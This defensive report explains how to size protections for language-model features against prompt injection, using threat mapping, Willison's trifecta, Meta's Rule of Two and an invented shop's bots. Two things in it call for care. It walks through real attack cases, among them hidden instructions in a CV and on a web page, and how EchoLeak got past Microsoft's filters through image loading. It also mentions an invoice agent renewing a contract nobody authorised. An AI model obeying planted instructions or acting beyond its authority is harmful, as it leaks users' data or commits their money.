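# Proportionate security for AI features: sizing a defence to the worst realistic harm

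## Why the defence should depend on the harm

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies increasingly build these models into existing products, for example to answer customers' questions or score job applications. A *feature* is the part of a product in which a language model reads input and produces text or actions. Proportionate security means matching a feature's defence to the damage an attacker could do through it. Companies need it because no known defence stops every attack on a language model, and strong defences tend to make a product worse for honest users. A company therefore has to decide how much protection each feature warrants, and that depends mostly on what an attacker who gained control of the feature could do with it.

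### One stream of text

A developer usually builds a feature by writing a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. When somebody uses the feature, the developer's software attaches outside content, such as a question, a web page or an email, and sends both to the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and the double bar means joining two strings end to end. In its example, p tells the model to act as a software engineer and fix the problems in a bug report, and d is the report. Joining the strings does not prevent whoever writes the report from including instructions too.

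Makers of chat models try to restore the difference with labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the model receives everything as a single run of tokens (the word fragments it works with), which labels divide into roles: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and material fetched by tools. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a fetched web page as information, not as instructions. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model respects them only because it learned to in training; no separate mechanism enforces them. When Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a passage, style had more influence than the label, so models represented fetched text written like a user's message largely as the user's. *A Lifecycle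 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the feature. In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) describes telling OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate whatever followed into French. The text that followed asked the model to turn it into the speech of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, and the model answered as a pirate.

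In the *indirect* form, the text sits in content that the model reads as it works, so the attacker doesn't need to use the feature. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In 2023 Mark Riedl, an academic, put a note to Microsoft's Bing on his profile page, in white text on a white background, asking it to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing began to describe him that way.

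A *jailbreak* is a user's own attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a chemist in a novel, hoping that the character will give a recipe the chatbot would otherwise refuse. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety rules inside the model.

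The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for sizing a defence because the victims differ, although a user can type text that does both. The jailbreaker is the user, and he usually gets text on his own screen. That can be serious if the text is dangerous, but it does not by itself give him anyone else's data or money. In an indirect injection, the user is typically the victim, and the model acts for a stranger with whatever permissions the user or the company has given it.

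### Why a full fix may never come

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued against expecting programmers' remedy for an earlier problem of this kind to work again. The NCSC is the branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security, and David C, who wrote the paper, is its technical director for platforms research.

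Most software queries databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's entry straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Attackers have read and altered whole databases this way. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they fix the query's structure beforehand and pass the visitor's entry separately as a value, so the database cannot treat any of it as an instruction.

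This works because SQL has a grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a parser can tell code from data in a query, whereas natural language has no such grammar and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper compares prompt injection with older attacks that exploit the same kind of confusion. Bounds checks and non-executable memory addressed buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program, and parameterised queries addressed SQL injection. The paper's table lists the remedy for prompt injection as "open".

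David C traces the difference to the model itself, which only predicts the next token and does not separate data from instructions. Developers can train a model to favour its real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the underlying technology still has no such distinction. He therefore compares the problem instead to a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into making a request on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that the people who deploy it can only reduce how often the trick works and how much damage it does.

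*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared mathematical space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it covers only models built that way, and it shows only that some attack must exist, so a shop cannot use it to work out how often attacks will succeed. David C is more careful and says there is "a good chance" that no complete fix will arrive. The practical advice does not depend on either claim, because it is enough that no fix exists now and nobody can say when one will.

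Limiting damage would still matter even if models could reliably separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that separation as an open research problem and expresses doubt that it would be enough on its own, because false data can mislead a system without containing any instruction. For example, a customer might lie that a parcel never arrived. If the model accepts the claim, the company still pays the refund.

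David C argues that once a model can call tools, a prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Protection should therefore rely on *deterministic controls*, which are limits enforced outside the model by ordinary code or permissions that hold whatever the model outputs. He still sees value in techniques that make injection harder and in logging that might catch an attacker during failed attempts, but he warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system's security cannot tolerate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all these measures, he concludes that the system may not be a good use of a language model.

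That last step is easy to skip because a team has usually promised the feature to somebody before anyone reviews its security. Official advice has since repeated it in several forms. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports NCSC guidance of May 2026 that an agent (a model that carries out tasks through tools) "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, since these may carry less risk than an agent.

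In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC issued interim advice that explicitly calls for controls in proportion to risk. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that organisations should first ask how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong, should not rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards, and should keep checking that the autonomy they grant matches the risk they will accept. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that they should add safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed that tolerance. This is a security agency's advice rather than a measurement of what works, and the NCSC says formal guidance will replace it.

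### "What's the worst that can happen?"

The practice of starting from the possible harm predates the official guidance. In the title of an April 2023 post, Willison asked what the worst outcome of prompt injection could be, and he answered that it depends on the application. Making his translator talk like a pirate did little harm. If a feature shows its output only to the person who typed the input, tricking it isn't a serious problem, even if the trick reveals the developer's prompt, which he advised treating as public.

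Willison contrasted this with a prototype voice assistant, built by the developer Justin Alvey, that searched its owner's email and sent replies. He asked what it would do with an incoming message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence. He had not run that attack, but he pointed to a working one by Kai Greshake and colleagues, who hid text in a web page that made Bing's chat assistant coax out the user's name and pass it on through a link. The email assistant had the same weakness as the translator but differed in its *reach*, meaning the data a feature can read, the actions it can take and the places it can send information to.

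In December, Willison (2023) advised developers in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* to assume that no fix was coming and that anyone who could get text into a system could trigger any action available to the model. He therefore recommended limiting the "blast radius" of an attack.

The large developers now say much the same about their own products. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison quotes at length in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, concludes that systems should be designed to limit the impact of manipulation even when it succeeds.

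OpenAI's reason is that real attacks have come to resemble attempts to deceive a person. One attack reported to it in 2025 was a polite email about a company restructuring. The email included a passing claim that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, it worked against ChatGPT half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss such messages, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

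OpenAI compares a model to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so ordinary software limits how much any customer can receive. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist deception better than a person does, while David C of the NCSC doubts that models' vulnerability to deception will ever go away. This disagreement changes little for a feature that ships this year, because both want a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

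### Threats with a known limit

The *worst realistic harm* is the largest loss that an attacker with a plausible motive, access and budget could cause through a feature before being stopped. A threat is *bounded* when enforced controls or the feature's lack of reach set a known upper limit on that loss. The loss from a bounded threat may still be large, and the loss from a threat with no known limit may turn out to be small. But without a known limit to compare with the price of a defence, a company cannot tell whether it is spending too much or too little.

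Three features of an invented online shop show the range.

The product bot uses the shop's public product pages to answer customers' questions. It cannot access orders or accounts, and its answers go only to the person who asked.

The returns bot reads a customer's complaint and decides whether to give money back. It can refund up to £40 per order.

The staff assistant reads the email that customers send to the shop and helps employees deal with it. It can also send replies.

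The product bot's limited access limits most of the harm it can do, since even an attacker who controls it completely would find nothing private to take. The harm from the returns bot is limited only if the payment software enforces the £40 limit. If the limit appears only in the prompt, an attacker can try to override it like any other instruction. Even when enforced, it limits only the loss on each order, and the total depends on how many orders an attacker can bring. Nobody can yet put a figure on the harm the staff assistant could do, because anyone can write to it, the mailbox holds other people's correspondence, and a reply can send that correspondence outside the company.

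A shop that chooses its defences without considering these differences can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to put heavy filters on the product bot. The bot then refuses to tell a customer whether a drain cleaner gives off poisonous fumes when mixed with bleach, because the question looks like a request for dangerous chemistry. This is a *false positive*, a legitimate request that a defence blocks. The filters cause many false positives and prevent little more than silly screenshots.

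Or it can rely only on a light filter to protect the staff assistant. The filter may stop most attempts in a test, but an attacker can keep rewording the email until one version passes, and nothing then limits what the attack can do. A filter can make attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't reduce the loss when one succeeds. The shop will probably discover the first mistake sooner, because customers complain about refusals. If people trust a filter too much, they may see no sign of trouble until an attack has worked.

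## Mapping what the feature can reach

Before a team estimates a loss, it needs to map what the feature can reach. The product description isn't enough for this. "Helps staff answer email", for example, leaves out which mailbox the feature works on, whose account the software uses and who else can put text in front of the model. Security engineers call this kind of work *threat modelling*, which means describing a system in enough detail to work out how someone could attack it.

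### Four questions and a checklist

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to ..." and, once the work is finished, "Did we do a good job?" The questions don't assume a particular technology, so they suit a language model as well as a payment system. According to *Threat Modeling*, a guide from his consultancy, Shostack + Associates, starting with the system's architecture lets a team concentrate on the parts that matter most, instead of on whatever a penetration test happened to find.

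The questions include no information about models, though, so a team that has never heard of indirect injection can answer "What can go wrong?" in good faith and leave it out.

*STRIDE* is a checklist of six kinds of security threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that nobody granted). In the traditional method, as described in Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a team splits the system into components, finds the *trust boundaries* (where data passes between parts trusted to different degrees) and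 goes through the list at each one.

The categories can be extended to AI. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) puts poisoned training data under tampering, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under information disclosure. A shop that rents its model can do little about either. It may benefit more from considering a dull category such as repudiation, because a team preoccupied with injection can easily forget to check whether it could later distinguish the assistant's emails from an employee's.

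STRIDE works best when each component has a fixed role, but Bishop Fox points out that an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. One malicious email can involve several STRIDE categories: the attacker plants an instruction, the model follows it using an employee's access, and customers' data leaves the company. A team that lists these steps in separate rows may rate each as minor and miss that they form one attack.

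*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) addresses this problem for a healthcare assistant. After applying STRIDE to every element of the assistant's diagram, Nagaraja and Bahsi rearranged the threats into trees. Each tree has an attacker's goal at the root, such as leaking patients' records, and the steps towards it underneath. In the simplest example, the attacker must gain control of what enters the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before injecting instructions. Many paths ran through the same few points, where one control could obstruct several attacks. This makes a good case for drawing paths instead of compiling lists. However, they analysed a representative design and based some of their scores on assumptions, so their work doesn't show that a hospital using the method would suffer fewer attacks.

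### Drawing the map

The map begins as a *data-flow diagram*, with separate boxes for the model, each source of text and each tool, and arrows wherever text moves between them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, says threat modelling is easier on separate components than on a broad system, which is a reason to map one feature at a time.

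The team then labels every arrow that leads into the model with who can write the text. This is often someone other than the owner of the system that stores it. For example, the shop owns its order database, but a customer typed the delivery instructions in it. If a stranger can fill in a field, the team should treat its contents as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists PDFs, code comments, calendar descriptions, database records and the output of other tools among the places where untrusted text can enter.

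Next the team lists the data, actions and destinations that make up the feature's reach. It should copy these from the software's actual permissions, because the prompt describes only what the developer hopes the model will do. OpenAI's guide gives the invented example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. It therefore helps to write the intended task beside each action, and to count everything else the permission allows as reach too.

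Finally, the team marks each point where something independent of the model decides whether an action goes ahead. Payment software that refuses anything over £40 qualifies, as does an employee who must approve a message, but an instruction in the prompt does not. OpenAI also separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews the agent's plans, and says a company should never rely on advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not occur automatically.

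The team can now trace forward from each piece of text that a stranger can write to everything the model could do after reading it. The team is looking for paths that lead to serious harm without passing through an independent check.

### What the controls leave

OpenAI suggests reading three quantities from such a map. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach, which is close to what this report means by reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after the company enforces its controls. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

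OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If a person must approve each message before it goes out, the agent can still read just as much, but the most an attacker can make it do by email without that approval is write a bad draft, rather than send a customer's file to a stranger.

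OpenAI warns that the approval doesn't undo the agent's reading of the records or prevent their disclosure through another permitted path. If the same agent can open web pages, for instance, it could put the records into a web request that nobody approves. The company would then have protected one route but left the possible damage almost as large as before. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data an agent reads and what it can send out.

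For a quick review, the maximum completed effect is probably the most useful of these quantities, since a team can find it by tracing the agent's actions to the point where someone else can intervene. OpenAI gives no formula for any of them. They help a team compare deployments, but the size of the harm has to be estimated separately.

### Two quick tests

A company with forty features cannot map them all in one week. Two short tests help it decide where to start.

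In June 2025, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker who can get text into a system with all three can trick it into fetching the private data and sending it to them. Willison interprets each capability broadly. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could get the model to process, and an external channel can be as simple as loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

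The test covers only data theft. The shop's returns bot could pass it, because the bot needs to see only the complaining customer's records and has nowhere to send them. But a customer can still get money from the bot by lying convincingly.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, widens the test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

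- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context partway through, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

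Meta explains the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads its owner's new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. It could run somewhere without sensitive data, such as a test environment, so there are no private emails to forward. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

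Each remedy makes the bot less helpful, and Meta presents the rule partly as a way to compare these losses. The rule also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, an agent might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's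 security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but applying it then depends largely on deciding which systems are sensitive. A team that reads [B] as "private data" will count only two properties for the returns bot and let it run unsupervised. If the team counts the payment software as a sensitive system, the bot has all three. The rule is therefore a poor substitute for the map's list of actions, because someone has to check that list to apply the rule correctly.

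A feature that handles untrusted input and private data can cause harm even if it has no power to act. An attacker's email could lead a bot that only summarises email to tell an employee that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the employee might then pay the attacker. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule does not address, but such misinformation could be expensive for a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer.

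Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. It concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary principles such as *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

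### One model, two deployments

Neither test has a place for the name of the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* makes the same point more formally by describing a deployment as a tuple, or ordered list:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, and C is the pipeline that assembles its prompt and context. D is the data sources the system can access, T is its tools and external interfaces, and A is the authority the company has delegated to it. H is human oversight and incident response. Two deployments can use the same model and have very different risks.

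The shop's product bot and its staff assistant could run on the same model, for example, but the survey would probably rate them differently. It gives a public chatbot without tools a typical priority of "medium" and an agent that handles email, calendars or a browser "high". These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they say the ratings should change with how sensitive the field is, how mature the controls are and how much authority the system has.

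The tuple usefully separates T from A. Two assistants may have the same email search tool, one through an account that can open only a single customer's messages and the other through an administrator's account. A diagram that shows only a box marked "email search" will look the same for both.

Replacing the model changes only M in the tuple. A better model may resist more attacks, but it doesn't reduce what a successful attacker could reach.

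### EchoLeak and the forgotten exit

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending one email. They named the attack EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker had no access to Copilot and could only send a message to an employee, but Copilot could read whatever that employee could read. The employee did not have to open the message. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, asking Copilot about a subject the message mentioned, such as leave of absence, was enough, because Copilot would then find the message and follow its instructions.

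Listing who can write each piece of text would have exposed this half of the attack. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' principle that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

The way out for stolen text would have been harder to spot from a list of Copilot's tools, because Copilot could not send email by itself. But its answers could contain images, which the chat window loaded automatically. Loading an image sends a request to a web address, and that address can include stolen text. Whoever runs the server can then read the text in its logs, without the employee clicking on anything.

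Microsoft had several defences in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming content, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy let the chat window load content only from approved domains. The researchers got past all of them. They worded the email as ordinary business for a human reader, and the classifier missed it. They wrote the link in a form the filter didn't recognise. One of the approved domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the policy allowed the chat window to contact that service, which passed the data on to the attacker.

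A team has to trace each path to a destination that cannot forward what it receives. "Approved Microsoft domains" would have looked like a final destination on a map, even though data could be forwarded from there. Meta's rule includes a similar precaution in its example of a travel assistant, which may visit addresses from trusted sources but not addresses it has put together itself.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down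 ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, instead describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In his trifecta post he adds that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by closing the route through which the data left. These routes are therefore worth mapping with particular care, since a company can often close them.

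Data may also leave by a route the company cannot monitor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. The attacker hid instructions in an email, directing the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the agent's servers rather than the user's computer, so the company's monitoring of its own browsers and machines could miss it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. A map should therefore record where each outgoing request starts as well as where it ends.

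### Memory and combined tools

Some features save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* warns that a malicious or mistaken memory can influence future sessions. The Rule of Two can miss this because it counts properties within a session. An agent might read a stranger's message on Monday, with no access to private data, and save a summary. On Tuesday, in a session with private data and the ability to send, it reads the summary as its own trusted note. Each session appears to have only two properties, although the stranger's text has reached the private data. A commentator in mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asked whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. A map of what the feature can reach should include it, and each saved note should record who wrote the text it is based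 on.

Tools that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If one team connects a tool that reads customer files and another adds a tool that posts messages to an outside service, each tool may pass its own review, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the files. For this reason, OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as alone. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can foresee every mixture. A single tool can create the same risk if it has several capabilities. GitHub's official MCP tool could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone might file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private contents.

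### The staff assistant, mapped

The developers of the online shop's staff assistant sit down to map it and start with the text it reads.

| Text the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The developer's prompt | The shop's developers |
| The employee's request | Staff |
| The email that needs an answer, with attachments | Anyone who has the address |
| Older emails that the assistant finds by searching | Staff, and anyone who has ever written to the shop |
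| Saved notes about customers | The assistant, based on what customers wrote |

A developer had added the notes so that the assistant would remember which customers prefer a phone call, but nobody had mentioned them to the shop's managers.

The assistant's account can search all the data in the shared mailbox, including customers' names, addresses, order details and complaints. The developers had assumed that the assistant reads only one customer's correspondence at a time. The mailbox also receives password-reset links for some of the shop's accounts with suppliers, so anyone who can read it may be able to get into those accounts.

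The assistant can search the mailbox, save notes and send email. The mail software lets it send to any recipient, though the team thinks of this ability as "reply". Allowing it to email only the original sender would help less than it seems to, because in an attack that sender is the attacker.

The destinations are therefore any email address and the employee's screen. The screen is included because of EchoLeak, since the assistant shows its summaries in a window that automatically loads images from any domain.

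The developers find no independent check on the assistant. The prompt tells it to discuss only the customer's own order, but no code enforces that. The effective blast radius therefore includes everything an attacker could do with the reachable surface. At worst, an attacker could make the assistant email a stranger any correspondence in the mailbox. The assistant has all three parts of Willison's trifecta and all three of Meta's properties, so under Meta's rule it should not run without supervision.

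When the developers trace forward from a stranger's email, they find several routes to harm. The assistant could search for other customers' messages and put them in a reply. It could put the same text in the address of an image, which the employee's window would then request. It could save a false note that affects how it treats a different email next month, or give the employee a misleading summary that leads them to do the damage themselves. Requiring an employee to approve each reply would add a check to the first route, but the image would load before the employee had anything to approve.

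## Estimating the worst realistic harm

A map shows what an attacker could reach through a feature. To estimate the damage, a team can start from David C's rule and assume that the attacker controls the feature's tools directly. The team then doesn't have to argue about which tricks would work on the model. An attacker of the returns bot could pay out up to £40 on any order he can bring to it. An attacker of the staff assistant would have the same access as a stranger sitting at an employee's desk with the mailbox open.

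The rule gives the worst conceivable harm, which is often far more than anyone would realistically cause. Suppose 6,000 of the shop's orders are recent enough to qualify for a refund. If the returns bot paid the maximum on all of them, the shop would lose £240,000. But thousands of customers would have to lie for that to happen, or somebody else would have to make claims on their orders, while nobody at the shop looked at the refunds.

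Emergency planners also have to estimate the worst realistic harm, from risks such as floods and power cuts. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The government uses these scenarios to keep its preparations proportionate, and it asks panels of experts to challenge them, partly to avoid groupthink. An online shop cannot convene a panel for every chatbot, but it can ask the staff who have handled its returns for years, because they probably know more than the developers about how customers cheat.

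### From conceivable to realistic

The team can narrow its estimate by asking who would attack the feature and what they would gain. For example, a customer might lie to the returns bot to keep the goods and get up to £40 back.

People who plant instructions in web pages have more varied motives. Google researchers searched an archive of the public web for known injection patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, found harmless pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, as well as some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts the archive at 2–3 billion crawled pages a month and says the researchers focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, leaving out social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also concludes that such text is already on the web, and describes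 it as a growing source of tension between automated systems and the sites they read.

A search for known patterns will miss attacks in new wording, and web pages are weak evidence of what people email to a shop. The range of motives is still useful to a team whose feature reads the web, because a team that pictures only thieves may overlook a seller who wants the assistant to recommend his products. One plausible attacker is enough to cause the worst realistic harm, so the team can't take comfort from the pranks either.

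The worst realistic harm also depends on what access an attack requires. Each false claim to the returns bot uses up an order, so a stranger with a script can't make 10,000 claims without 10,000 orders. Attacks on the staff assistant have no such limit, because anyone can send it an email.

Some of the harm would happen without the feature. Customers lied to human clerks about missing parcels long before the shop had a bot, and the clerks believed some of them. If the bot pays 200 false claims a day and clerks would have paid 20 of them, the shop loses money on all 200, but the feature is responsible for only 180.

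Attacks on a bot can also spread faster than attacks on a clerk. Lying to a person takes some nerve, and a lie that works on one clerk may fail with the next. But once someone finds a message that works on a bot, they can post it on a forum for other customers to paste in. The same message may also work at other companies that rent the bot from the same supplier.

Finally, the team has to ask how long the attack would go on before someone noticed and stopped it. Teams easily forget this question because the answer depends on company habits that the feature's design documents won't mention, such as how often anyone reads the refund report.

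### A figure for the returns bot

The answers fit into a simple formula:

worst realistic harm = (loss per act × acts per day × days until stopped) + harm that cannot be undone

An act is one thing the attacker gets the feature to do, such as paying a refund. The days run from the first successful act until the company stops the attack, including any delay between noticing the problem and switching the feature off. The last term covers damage that outlasts the attack and isn't already included in the daily losses.

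For the returns bot, the loss per act is £40, assuming that the payment software enforces the limit. The team supposes that a successful story spreads on a forum for bargain hunters and brings in 200 false claims a day. Someone in the finance department checks refunds twice a week, so the team assumes that three days would pass before the shop stopped the claims:

£40 × 200 × 3 = £24,000

The last term is close to zero here because the formula already counts the refunds as lost and the bot has no secrets to leak.

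Only the £40 is enforced. The other two numbers are judgements, so it helps to check how much the result depends on them.

| Days until stopped | 50 false claims a day | 200 false claims a day | 600 false claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |
| 3 | £6,000 | £24,000 | £72,000 |
| 10 | £20,000 | £80,000 | £240,000 |

With 200 claims a day, the loss is £8,000 if the shop stops the claims after one day and £80,000 if it stops them after ten. Checking refunds every day could therefore cut the £24,000 loss by two-thirds without changing the bot. The largest figure in the table equals the conceivable maximum, because 600 claims a day for ten days would use up all 6,000 orders.

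The table assumes the number of claims stays the same each day, which is unlikely if the method is spreading. Suppose 50 customers try it on the first day and the number doubles daily. After three days they would have made 350 claims and cost the shop £14,000, which is less than the main estimate. But on the seventh day they would run out of orders to claim on. A shop that sees a few odd refunds on Monday therefore can't assume it has until next week to look into them.

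Watching for failed tool calls, as David C advises, could shorten the delay. For instance, if someone persuades the returns bot to request a £400 refund, the payment software will reject it, and that rejection is worth an alert. This won't help against a customer who claims £35 for a parcel he actually received, because no tool call fails.

The £24,000 is what the shop would lose if the attack happened. The expected frequency of such attacks is a separate estimate, and combining the two too early can make a serious loss look small just because it is rare.

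### Damage that outlasts the attack

For the staff assistant, the formula's last term accounts for nearly all the harm. An attacker's email could make the assistant search the mailbox and send out what it finds within minutes. If the shop switched the assistant off the next morning, the attacker would still have the messages.

Suppose the mailbox contains messages from 30,000 customers, and telling each one about the theft and answering their questions costs the shop £2 on average. That comes to £60,000 before any compensation or fines. The shop would pay this whether it noticed the theft after one day or ten.

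An estimate of £60,000 for the worst realistic harm would leave out the password-reset links the team found when it mapped the mailbox. Someone who used one to get into a supplier's account might be able to order goods in the shop's name. The loss would depend on how much credit the supplier gives and how carefully it checks orders, and the shop may not know either.

In this case the team should record that the harm has no known limit, and list separately what it could and couldn't price. A manager who sees £60,000 in a spreadsheet six months later will probably take it for a maximum, when it is closer to a minimum for a theft of the whole mailbox. The developers can also remove the part of the harm that they can't estimate by keeping reset links out of the mailbox.

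### What severity scales measure

Large software companies also rank the harm from attacks on AI, but they do so to decide which reported flaws to fix first and how much to pay the people who report them. Their scales are public, so a smaller company can compare its own ranking with them.

Microsoft bases the severity of a prompt injection on what the attacker achieves. The flaw is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click on something first. EchoLeak fits the description of a Critical flaw. Microsoft doesn't count extracting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability.

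An attack that extracts what another user typed is rated Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is general or public. Microsoft defines these classes of data in its severity scale for online services, mainly by the consequences of a leak. For example, leaking "highly confidential" data would do significant harm to the business or its customers, while leaking "confidential" data would do moderate harm. A shop could sort the contents of its mailbox in the same way before trying to estimate what a leak would cost.

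Microsoft judges harmful content separately. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, and gives it no severity rating.

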